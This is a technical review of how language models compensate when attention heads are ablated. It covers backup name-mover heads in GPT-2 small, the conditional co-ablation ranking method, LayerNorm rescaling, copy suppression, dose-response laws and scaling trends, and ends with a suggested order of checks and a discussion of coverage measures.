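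In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 out of 2.57, or 11%, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. Neither paper explains the gap, but their methods differ. Gong and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with zeros instead of means, which tends to do more damage. They also used one main sentence template, while Wang and colleagues used 15 and started from a logit difference of 3.56. Neither paper varied these choices one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributes. Some of the gap may be due to sampling, because removing the same heads in another of Gong and colleagues' experiments lowered the logit difference by 0.23 out of 2.58. In both studies, the loss is small compared with what the name movers write.

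### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues' second search required knowing which two names to compare. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), needs only a set of prompts and a list of primary heads. It ranks every other head by how much its importance grows when the primary heads are removed.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and measure how much the logits change.
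3. Ablate all the primary heads together and record the new logits.
4. Ablate the primary heads plus each candidate, and measure how much the logits change from step 3.
5. Subtract the change in step 2 from the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

A dormant backup has a small change in step 2 and a large one in step 4, so it scores high. An irrelevant head has small changes in both steps. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores about zero, however important it is.

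The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the prompts:

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is its intact probability, and v̄ is the weighted average change. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't alter the probabilities, and the formula correctly gives that change a size of zero.

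The measure covers the whole vocabulary, so researchers can use the method without knowing the right answer. But a high score doesn't show that a head supports that answer. For each of the eight documented backups, less than 1% of the measured change was in the direction that separates the two names. A head could score highly by working against the behaviour or by changing an unrelated part of the output, so researchers still have to test what the selected heads do.

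With three primary heads, the change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of seven interactions: one with each primary head, one with each pair of them, and one with all three. CoAx bases its score on the total, so it doesn't show which interactions produced the change, and interactions in opposite directions can cancel. But it takes much less compute than measuring each interaction separately. GPT-2 small has 141 candidates once the three name movers are excluded, so CoAx needs 284 runs over the prompts, two for each candidate and two that all candidates share. With 48 prompts on one graphics processor, this took about 6 seconds. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, took 6 minutes.

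### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model can fail completely by constructing a simple case. Let q be 1 while the primary heads work and 0 once they are gone, let b be the backup's activity, and let w be the contribution to the logits that the behaviour needs:

logits = everything else + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

While q is 1, the term with b disappears, so the backup's gradient is zero and removing the backup changes nothing. An unconnected head with the same activity would give the same measurements. When q falls to 0, the backup supplies all of w, while the unconnected head still supplies nothing. A score computed in the intact model from only a head's activity, gradient and single-lesion damage cannot distinguish these two heads.

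The proof doesn't cover methods that compare a candidate with the primary heads or use knowledge of the task. Gong and colleagues found that such methods can do well on IOI. The documented backups already paid far more attention to the correct name than other heads (0.19 compared with 0.03), and their activity tended to rise and fall with that of the name movers. These clues can help identify candidates, but they don't show what a head does after the primary heads are removed.

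### How well CoAx recovers the known backups

To test the method, Gong and colleagues gave it the three name movers and checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backups among the 141 candidates. Their measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Ranking by | Model state used | ROC-AUC |
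|---|---|---|
| Change from a single lesion | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
| Change in step 4 only | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth of a gradient score | Both | 0.938 |
| CoAx: step 4 minus step 2 | Both | 0.941 |
| Step 4 divided by step 2 | Both | 0.984 |

Comparing each head's importance in the intact and damaged models matters more than exactly how importance is measured. Testing only the damaged model mixes newly important heads with those that were important all along. Once the researchers subtracted each head's score in the intact model, even a gradient estimate did almost as well as the full set of lesions.

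An AUC of 0.941 still leaves many mistakes at the top of the list, because 133 of the 141 candidates aren't documented backups. Of the eight documented backups, four were in CoAx's top eight and about six were in its top 20. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction because it fits their result about interactions and avoids dividing by numbers close to zero. Someone looking for backups could calculate both from the same runs.

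Some apparent mistakes may be real backups, since the original list used an arbitrary cutoff. That list also came from the same kind of lesion that CoAx uses, which could inflate CoAx's score. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing any primary heads. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three already on the original list and two new ones, 11.1 and 11.6. CoAx recovered the five with an AUC of 0.983, while the single-lesion ranking scored 0.444.

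Several other checks also came out well:

- All eight documented backups are in the last three layers, so a method that simply favoured late heads would seem to work. When the researchers ranked only the heads in those layers, CoAx still scored 0.909.
- Replacing outputs with means, random samples or random noise instead of zeros gave between 0.961 and 0.974.
- Sixteen prompts were enough for 0.931, compared with 96 in the main test.
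- Removing heads also changes the rescaling in layer normalisation, which can alter the effect of every later head. Holding the scale at its intact value raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling didn't create the result.

### Removing the wrong primary heads

The documented backups respond to losing the name movers in particular, rather than to any serious damage to the model. To test this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in the damage their removal did, the overall change it caused in the output, and their depth in the model. When they treated these sets as the primary heads, the AUC averaged about 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the real name movers on the same prompts.

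Removing heads from earlier in the same circuit didn't work well either. The S-inhibition heads gave an AUC of 0.688 and the induction heads 0.359, though removing either group did more than four times as much damage as removing the name movers. A likely reason is that the backups, like the name movers, depend on these earlier heads for the signal about which name to avoid. The method therefore looks for backups to the heads the researcher chooses, and it may miss them if the backups also depend on those heads.

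Leaving out some primary heads did much less harm than including extra heads. Using only one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, and using two gave 0.97. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A researcher who is unsure of some primary heads should start with the ones that have the best evidence.

### Testing whether the selected heads compensate

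Ranking the right heads highly doesn't prove that they keep the behaviour going. As Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers one by one, the average damage from also removing a documented backup rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102. The damage also rose gradually when they weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, while random heads showed no such growth. The backups seem to respond in proportion to the loss rather than switching on only when all three name movers are gone.

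The researchers then removed the name movers and froze a set of heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. The frozen heads keep their normal contribution but can't respond to the removal, so any further fall in the logit difference measures how much their response was helping.

| Heads frozen | Further fall in logit difference | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
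| CoAx's top 8 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top 8 by step 4 only | 0.03 | 1 |
| Top 8 by activity that varies with the name movers' | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top 8 by the best intact gradient score | 1.36 | 0 |
| 8 random heads | 0.27, varying widely | 0.25 on average |

Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57, so their response does help. Freezing the heads CoAx selected lowered it more. Freezing the gradient score's top eight heads lowered it by 1.36, even though none were documented backups. Freezing would also lower the logit difference if it kept a head opposing the right answer when the lesion would normally have made it stop. A large fall shows that a head's response helps compensate for the lesion, but not that the head is a backup.

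Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the selected heads made the circuit more complete. They measured incompleteness as the difference between how much performance the full model and the circuit each lose when the name movers are removed. It was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding CoAx's top eight heads to the circuit without backups lowered it to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. Adding the heads with the largest changes in step 4 lowered it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup and freezing them had almost no effect. Lower incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right heads.

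Removing CoAx's eight heads along with the name movers should have the same effect as removing the documented backups with them. On individual prompts, the logit differences after these two removals were 0.99 apart on average. Gong and colleagues describe this as a close match, but random sets of heads were 1.24 away, so CoAx was only about a fifth closer. CoAx's advantage over random sets was larger on the model's full output probabilities, where its distance from the documented result was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random sets.

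The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests with different primary heads and sentence forms in GPT-2 small, CoAx scores correlated positively with the benefit of each head's response in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. A second test used eight other models on sequences of repeated random tokens, with each model's four main induction heads as the primary heads. Removing CoAx's top ten candidates along with these did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models. But candidates chosen by single lesions did more damage than CoAx's in three models, and the best gradient score had a slightly higher average across model families. This test also counts damage from heads that were already important before the primary heads were removed, so it can't show how many of the selected heads were backups.

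### How many heads to remove

Removing too few heads together can leave a backup working, while removing too many can break the behaviour by damaging the model in general. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, chose how many to remove by trying several thresholds on an induction task, where the model sees a sequence such as A B … A and should predict B. For each head, Xu measured the attention from the second A to B as a multiple of what B would get if the head spread its attention evenly over all tokens. Xu then removed all the heads above a threshold together, using thresholds of 2, 10, 30, 50 and 100 in turn.

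The damage levelled off after a few heads were removed. This took six heads in Pythia 1B, though removing just the three above the threshold of 50 caused 94% of the damage. It took four heads in OLMoE and two in OLMo 1B, both open models from another developer. This plateau suggests that the remaining heads with the same attention pattern add nothing.

But the score started very close to its floor, with the intact models predicting the right token in only 4.05%, 4.80% and 1.00% of cases. With 2,000 test sequences, 1.00% is 20 correct answers, so the 5% difference Xu reports between two thresholds for OLMo 1B would be a single sequence. A sweep that tracked the right token's logit would avoid this problem.

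Xu's experiment with a 51-million-parameter model is more convincing because the intact model performed well. The model had to recall a code word from earlier in the text, and removing four heads lowered its accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20. Removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. For lesions like these, Xu recommends removing all the heads in the affected layers as a second control, to show the total damage those layers can account for.

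A threshold on attention can miss backups that attend differently from the primary heads. In the IOI circuit, heads 9.7 and 11.2 both favour the subject over the correct name, so a search for heads that attend to the correct name could miss them. A low threshold helps with borderline cases. Xu found that a threshold of twice the even share kept roughly 21% to 38% of heads, which is a reasonable set of candidates but too many to call a circuit.

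A larger drop in performance doesn't mean that the removed heads were better chosen. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the documented backups, GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name on 71% of prompts. When they removed the name movers and the eight heads ranked highest by a gradient score instead, this fell to 18%, although none of those eight was a documented backup. Removing heads that supply information to the whole circuit can do more harm than removing its backups, so a large drop may come from breaking something that the primary and backup heads share.

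### Pruning a large lesion

If a large joint lesion stops the behaviour, a researcher can find out which parts of it were necessary by restoring one head at a time. If the behaviour stays absent, the head can stay on. If the behaviour returns, the head has to go back into the lesion. Chen and colleagues' analysis of gates predicts what will be left at the end:

| Gate | Smallest lesion with the full effect | Smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour |
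|---|---|---|
| OR | All inputs | Any one input |
| AND | Any one input | All inputs |
| ADDER | All inputs | All inputs |

Heads that can replace one another all remain in the pruned lesion, because restoring any of them would bring the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs several heads jointly, only one of them remains, and the order of pruning determines which. Pruning in several different orders can help distinguish these cases. A head that appears in every pruned lesion may be one of several alternatives, while heads that swap places from one lesion to another are probably jointly necessary. Testing the groups separately and together should then confirm which is the case.

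The last column shows why a small circuit that performs well is a poor place to look for backups. When several components can do the same job, a search for the fewest necessary parts favors keeping only one of them.

### When no compact backup turns up

A researcher may remove a circuit, search the damaged model again and find no small group of heads that took over. If the behaviour disappeared with the circuit, there may have been no backup. If much of the behaviour survived, something is still producing it, and the search could have failed for several reasons.

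The compensation may be spread over many heads. In GPT-2 small, heads outside the documented backups supplied about half of it, and a search for the top eight heads would miss much of a response spread this widely. The compensation may also come from the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues didn't ablate in their search for the circuit. Or the list of primary heads may be wrong. Including four unrelated heads made CoAx much less accurate, and ablating heads that the backups depend on can stop the backups from responding at all.

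A search restricted to small sets of heads can rule out only a backup made of a few heads. To look for a more widely spread backup, a researcher can apply the CoAx comparison to random groups of the remaining heads, removing them first from the intact model and then from the model without its primary heads, and increasing the size of the groups. If removing the same groups does much more damage in the second case, the remaining heads share the work even though no small set stands out. If there is no difference, the next step is to repeat the comparison with MLPs.

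## Checking that the compensation comes from a backup

A behaviour can persist after attention heads are removed even if no backup has taken over. Other parts of the model may already have been producing some of it, components that opposed it may have stopped doing so, or the final normalisation step may have scaled up the remaining signal. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) use "self-repair" to mean the gap between a head's direct effect and the smaller damage from removing it, whatever the cause. Attributing that gap to a backup therefore requires ruling out the other causes.

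### A backup and a counterweight can look the same

Suppose two models both have a logit difference of 3, and a primary head, A, contributes 3 in each. In the first model, head B is a backup that adds nothing while A is active and 2 once A is ablated. In the second, B is a counterweight that subtracts 2 while A is active and nothing once A is ablated, and the rest of the model adds 2 in both cases.

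| Logit difference | B is a backup | B is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 3 |
| A removed | 2 | 2 |
| A removed, B frozen at its intact output | 0 | 0 |
| B removed | 3 | 5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 2 |

Removing A lowers the score by 1 in both models, and freezing B lowers it by another 2. The interaction is also +2 in both, so a positive interaction doesn't prove that B is a backup. The last two rows distinguish the models. Removing B from the intact model improves the score if B is a counterweight and changes nothing if it is a backup. Once A is gone, removing B changes nothing if it is a counterweight but lowers the score a lot if it is a backup. In the counterweight model, the score of 2 that remains after A is removed comes from components that were already contributing it in the intact model.

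GPT-2 small's documented backups pass this test as a group. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing them from the intact model lowered the logit difference by 0.30, while removing them after the name movers had been removed lowered it by 1.02. The 133 heads outside both groups are harder to classify. About two-thirds of the rise in their total contribution only brought it from below zero to zero, which could be because some heads pushed less strongly against the correct answer.

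### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in the 32-layer model Chinchilla 7B, using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Their score was the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, relative to the average logit. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on another prompt, and used 15 such prompts because single replacements gave noisy results. They compared how much each later layer contributed to the score before and after the replacement.

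In the paper's main example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers had been lowering that logit, and they lowered it less after the removal. Both changes raise the logit, but only the change in layer 20 looks like a backup.

*The Hydra Effect* repeated this for every layer on 1,209 prompts. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most regular at layer 23, where the lost direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. But according to the paper, almost all the compensation at that layer came from MLPs that reduced their opposition, so it was mostly not a backup. These figures therefore don't measure the strength of backup heads. Removing whole layers also can't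 show which heads responded to the loss of which others.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether models also compensate for the loss of a single head on ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from The Pile, its training data, and replaced each head's output, one at a time, with that head's output on unrelated text. They did the same with models from other families, including GPT-2 and Llama. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

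Many heads in the later layers of every model family showed self-repair, but it was partial and noisy. For the same head, the model compensated for almost none of the lost effect on some tokens and for more than all of it on others, where removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the damage from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and they identified two mechanisms that involve no backup.

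### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

Before the final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, LayerNorm divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. A useful head often writes in a direction that other components also write in, so removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect. If S is the divisor before the lesion and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component responds, then:

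change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that 15, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The change in S offsets more than half of the 0.5 drop expected from removing the head, even though no other component changes its output.

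In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP in each layer read the same input in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for such heads. They replaced the output of one of these heads in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where the head mattered most. LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when the replacement was the head's output on other text, on 99% when it was the head's mean output, and on all of them when it was zeros.

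Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though elsewhere they call this 30% of the self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the model compensates for 0.6 of it, a LayerNorm contribution of 0.3 is 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. The 30% is an average, and it depends on counting negative values as 0% and values above 100% as 100%. They treat it as a rough indication that the mechanism matters.

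The logit difference is less affected by this problem than a single logit. LayerNorm's divisor scales all logits by the same factor, so a change that makes them 2% larger adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56, and it can't change which name ranks higher. A researcher can measure the effect directly by holding the divisor at its value from the intact model during the lesion and seeing how much of the compensation disappears.

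### Copy suppression and anti-erasure

A copy-suppression head attends to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. McDougall and colleagues described this behavior in 2023 for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts the name less strongly, so the copy-suppression head lowers the name's logit by less.

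Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. They removed the ten strongest retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit, much as name movers do. The copy-suppression heads subtracted 0.41 from the logit difference in the intact model, and 0.32 less than that after the removal. The total self-repair was 0.97, so this reduction accounted for about a third of it.

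If a suppressor only stops suppressing the token, it can raise the score by no more than it was subtracting, in this case 0.41. It can exceed that limit if it starts to promote the token, as head 10.7 did when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. It's therefore worth recording a component's contribution before and after the lesion. Changes from −0.7 to 0 and from 0 to +0.7 both raise the score by 0.7, but the first is a release of suppression and the second is new support.

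MLP neurons can also oppose a head's signal. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron's subtraction disappears too. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's opposition "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure". They removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer compensated most. On each of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most had usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model, and it lowered it less without the head. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so checking only the sign of the layer's total would have missed these neurons.

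The neurons involved also varied with the text. No neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect that around 40% of the layer's neurons also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the changes in a few leading neurons can add up to more than the layer's total compensation.

This kind of opposition is common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the vectors written by neighbouring layers was about −0.2. When they changed how much one layer wrote, the correction in the next layer changed roughly in proportion. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the results on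 GPT-2 small's name movers.

### Activations that never occur in normal use

A lesion can also produce internal states that no text would produce, and later components aren't trained to handle them. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of this. When they zeroed one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been raising it.

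A gentler intervention can show whether compensation depends on such extreme changes. Gupta and colleagues left ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M running but rounded their weights to 4-bit precision, using a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, so this circuit compensates even when the heads are still running.

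Ahmad and colleagues provide a way to measure how far a replacement value is from a component's normal range. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one that differs only in the fact asserted. Let a be the component's activation on the current prompt, a′ its activation on the partner, and v the replacement value. The dose, λ, is:

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

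A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 puts it halfway between the two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Replacing it with 5 gives a dose of 0 on both statements and removes the distinction between them. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −1.67 on the true statement, which moves the activation past the false statement's value. On the false statement the dose is +1.67, which strengthens the signal that the lesion was supposed to remove.

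Replacing activations with their mean avoids this on average but not on every prompt. For GPT-2 small's name mover heads, the median dose was close to 0, but the dose fell outside the range −1 to +1 on 8% of prompt pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6.

### Compensation as a straight line

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further and argues that what looks like self-repair is a connection that was already active before the lesion. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The task was to classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer.

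The researchers then chose 81 components that come after these core neurons and whose output weights raise or lower words related to truth and falsity. Most were single neurons, and the others were parts of attention heads or MLPs. At each dose of the core, they gave one later component the activation it had on the partner statement, with the core dosed there as well. The resulting fall in the margin between the right and wrong answers is that component's contribution, E. They found that E changes almost in a straight line:

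E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is the slope, and "own" is the component's contribution at a dose of 0, when the core no longer distinguishes true from false. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes "counterweights", because they contribute more as the core's signal weakens, and call the other 16 "relays", because they pass the signal on.

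The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. But joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the lines' error, so the true responses bend slightly. The figure of 68 counts components with a measurable slope, including some that fit a straight line poorly. The results are good evidence that most of these components respond gradually within the normal range, but weaker evidence for an exact linear law.

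Nor does a negative slope show that a component opposed the right answer in the intact model. The intact dose is +1, so its contribution there is own + γ. The fitted values for three of the components labelled as counterweights show how different they can be:

| Component | own | γ | Intact contribution | Contribution at dose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, a layer 38 neuron | −0.195 | −0.653 | −0.848 | −0.195 |
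| Mistral, a layer 24 neuron | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 |
| Mistral, part of a layer 22 head | +0.302 | −0.083 | +0.219 | +0.302 |

The Gemma neuron opposes the right answer, but less strongly once the core's signal weakens, so it is a counterweight. The Mistral neuron contributes almost nothing until the core's signal weakens and then supports the right answer, as a dormant backup would. The part of the Mistral head supports the right answer throughout, and more strongly after the signal weakens.

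The dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof would also count as a counterweight under this definition. Its contribution is (1 − q) × b × w, where q falls from 1 to 0 as the primary heads fail. If q falls in proportion to the dose, the contribution is a straight line with intercept bw and slope −bw. The linear law therefore describes how a component responds to a loss, but the slope alone can't distinguish a backup from a suppressor.

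### Which of GPT-2 small's heads follow the law

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on indirect object identification. They dosed name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured ten heads in layers 10 and 11. They counted a head as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero and any curve in its response was small compared with the slope.

| Head | Role in Wang and colleagues' circuit | γ | Follows the law |
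|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | None | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No |

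Seven heads follow the law, all with negative slopes, and four of them are on Wang and colleagues' list of backups. Ahmad and colleagues also label head 11.6 a backup. It isn't on that list, but Gong and colleagues found it in a separate search for heads that copy the correct name. Of the other four backups on the list, 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, and the intervention couldn't reach 9.0 and 9.7 because they are in the same layer as the dosed name movers.

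The test is least informative about the heads that most resemble backups. Of the four documented backups that behave much like name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10), only 10.10 follows the law, and its slope is the smallest of the seven. The documented backups with the largest slopes, 11.2 and 10.2, behave differently from name movers. Ahmad and colleagues also left the third name mover, 10.0, active, which may have kept some backups from responding.

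Between the intact dose and a dose of 0, head 10.7's contribution rises by 0.89, compared with a total of 0.25 for the four backups that follow the law. The test therefore strongly supports the view that weaker suppression accounts for much of the recovery, but researchers already knew that 10.7 opposed the right answer. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers dosed 10.7 as well. The number of heads that follow the law depends on the analysis, since all ten qualified under the version used for the larger models.

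The table gives slopes but not intercepts, so it can't show whether each head opposed or supported the right answer. Gong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the backups as a group already supported it before the lesion and supported it more afterwards. These heads have negative slopes, like Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights, but still act as backups.

### Where the two accounts disagree

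Much of the disagreement is about terminology. A trained model's weights are fixed during the test, so they determine how each component will respond to any lesion. "Recruiting a backup" and "releasing a standing connection" can both describe a later head whose contribution rises because its input changed. Both teams also compare a component's importance before and after a lesion.

One way to distinguish some versions of the accounts is to weaken the primary heads slightly. A backup that switches on only after a large loss should not respond, whereas under the dose law its contribution should start to rise immediately. The evidence from GPT-2 small favours the dose law, since Gong and colleagues' partial lesions also produced a gradual rise. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have a true threshold, and their results don't rule this out.

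The other measurement is the further damage from removing the candidates once the primary heads are gone, and in GPT-2 small it is evidence for real backups. Most likely, therefore, real backups respond gradually and weaker suppression adds to the recovery.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that the better a component's input weights matched the core's output, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the connections exist before the lesion. But a backup could depend on such a connection as much as a suppressor does, and the match doesn't predict whether the slope is positive or negative.

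### Separating the sources of repair

Gupta and colleagues measured each source of compensation in the same experiment. They split the damage from a lesion as follows:

damage = contribution lost − suppression released − extra support from other components − change due to rescaling

The "other components" are all the heads and MLPs that the researchers neither removed nor classified as copy-suppression heads. The term for these components is a net change, so it can include anti-erasure as well as backups.

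The researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one after another. As they removed more heads, the other components contributed more and suppression fell, until almost none was left by the tenth head. Releasing the remaining suppression could therefore offset little of any further loss.

They then used a path cut to find out what the later heads were responding to, removing the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads while all other components still received it. The copy-suppression heads reduced their suppression under this cut, as they had after the full lesion, so they respond directly to the retrieval signal. The backup heads had contributed more after the full lesion, but under the path cut their contributions stayed about the same or fell slightly, so their response seems to depend on wider changes in the model. The path cut separated two groups of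 heads that both contribute more after a lesion and that a negative slope would not distinguish.

### What changes with model size

The researchers compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted each lesion to remove about 0.8 of direct contribution to the logit difference and tested it on 2,000 new prompts. Positive numbers in the middle four columns indicate effects that offset the loss.

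| Model | Contribution lost | Suppression released | Other heads | MLPs | Rescaling | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.58 | +0.17 | −0.01 | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | +1.11 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | +0.75 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | +0.17 | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.05 | 0.58 |

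The three smaller models compensated for the entire loss, the 410M model mainly through released suppression and the 1B and 1.4B models almost entirely through other heads. Checking only that the behaviour survived would not reveal this difference.

The three larger models compensated for about a third to a half of the loss. One reason is that they had less copy suppression to release. In a separate measurement on intact models, copy suppression subtracted about 1.1 from the logit difference at 410M and only 0.2 at 12B. The other heads also provided less net support, but their response still mattered. When Gupta and colleagues froze the 34 heads that accounted for most of the positive response in the 12B model, the damage rose by 0.30, far more than the net contribution of 0.07 in the table. The difference may arise because some of these heads' effect passes through later components, or because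 other heads cancel part of it.

Freezing a backup head can also underestimate how much it compensates. In the 1B model, a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response, but freezing it raised the damage by only 0.10. When the researchers also froze the copy-suppression heads, the damage rose by another 0.94, to about the full contribution lost. Suppression probably didn't weaken while the backup kept the name's signal strong, but did weaken once the backup was frozen, which compensated for the loss instead.

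The decline with size is clear here but may not be general. The evidence comes from one task and one training run per size, and most of the decline occurs between 1.4B and 2.8B. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in OPT, another family of open models. When they rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. But Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the loss in McGrath and colleagues' study, compared with about 32% for Pythia-6.9B here. The two experiments used different tasks, lesions and scores, so the gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

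### An order of checks

The cheaper checks come first, because they may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Compare the direct contribution of the removed heads with the damage. If the two are about equal, there is no net compensation to explain, and any surviving behaviour probably comes from parts of the model that were already producing it.
2. Hold the final LayerNorm divisor at its intact value and repeat the lesion. Compensation that disappears was due to rescaling.
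3. Use a different replacement value, preferably one from a matched prompt, and try weakening the heads in steps. Be suspicious of compensation that appears only with zeros.
4. List the components whose contributions rose, with their values before and after the lesion. Count a rise from a negative value towards zero as weaker opposition, and check MLP neurons individually.
5. Remove the candidate backups from the intact model, then remove them together with the primary heads. Backups should do much more damage in the second case. If removing them improves the intact model and does no further damage after the primary heads are gone, they are counterweights.
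6. Freeze the candidates and the known suppressors at their intact outputs, separately and together. Freeze some heads that hardly responded as a control, since freezing can cause damage of its own.

A claim to have found a backup depends most on the fifth check. The other checks show how much of the compensation comes from the backup and how much from other causes.

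## What coverage measures capture

Once researchers have found a set of heads, they usually want to say how much of the behaviour it accounts for. "Coverage" is a natural word for this, but it doesn't seem to be the name of any standard measure. Papers on circuits report faithfulness, completeness, flip rates and shares of a score destroyed. A claim that some heads "cover 90%" of a behaviour could therefore mean at least four things:

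- The heads reproduce 90% of the score when the other heads are ablated.
- Ablating the heads removes 90% of the score.
- Ablating the heads changes the answer on 90% of the examples.
- The heads include 90% of the components that really carry out the behaviour.

In a model with backups, the first figure can be 100% while the second and third are zero.

### The formulas

Let M be the full model, C the circuit and K a set of heads within the circuit. F is the average score over the prompts, so F(C) is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and M∖K is the full model with K ablated. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness as a gap, where smaller is better:

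faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

For their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the gap is 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the score. They ablated only attention heads and left every MLP running. The model could not do the task without the first MLP, or without all the later MLPs together, though it could do without any single later one. The 87% is therefore the share of the score that the circuit's heads reproduce with the help of all the model's MLPs.

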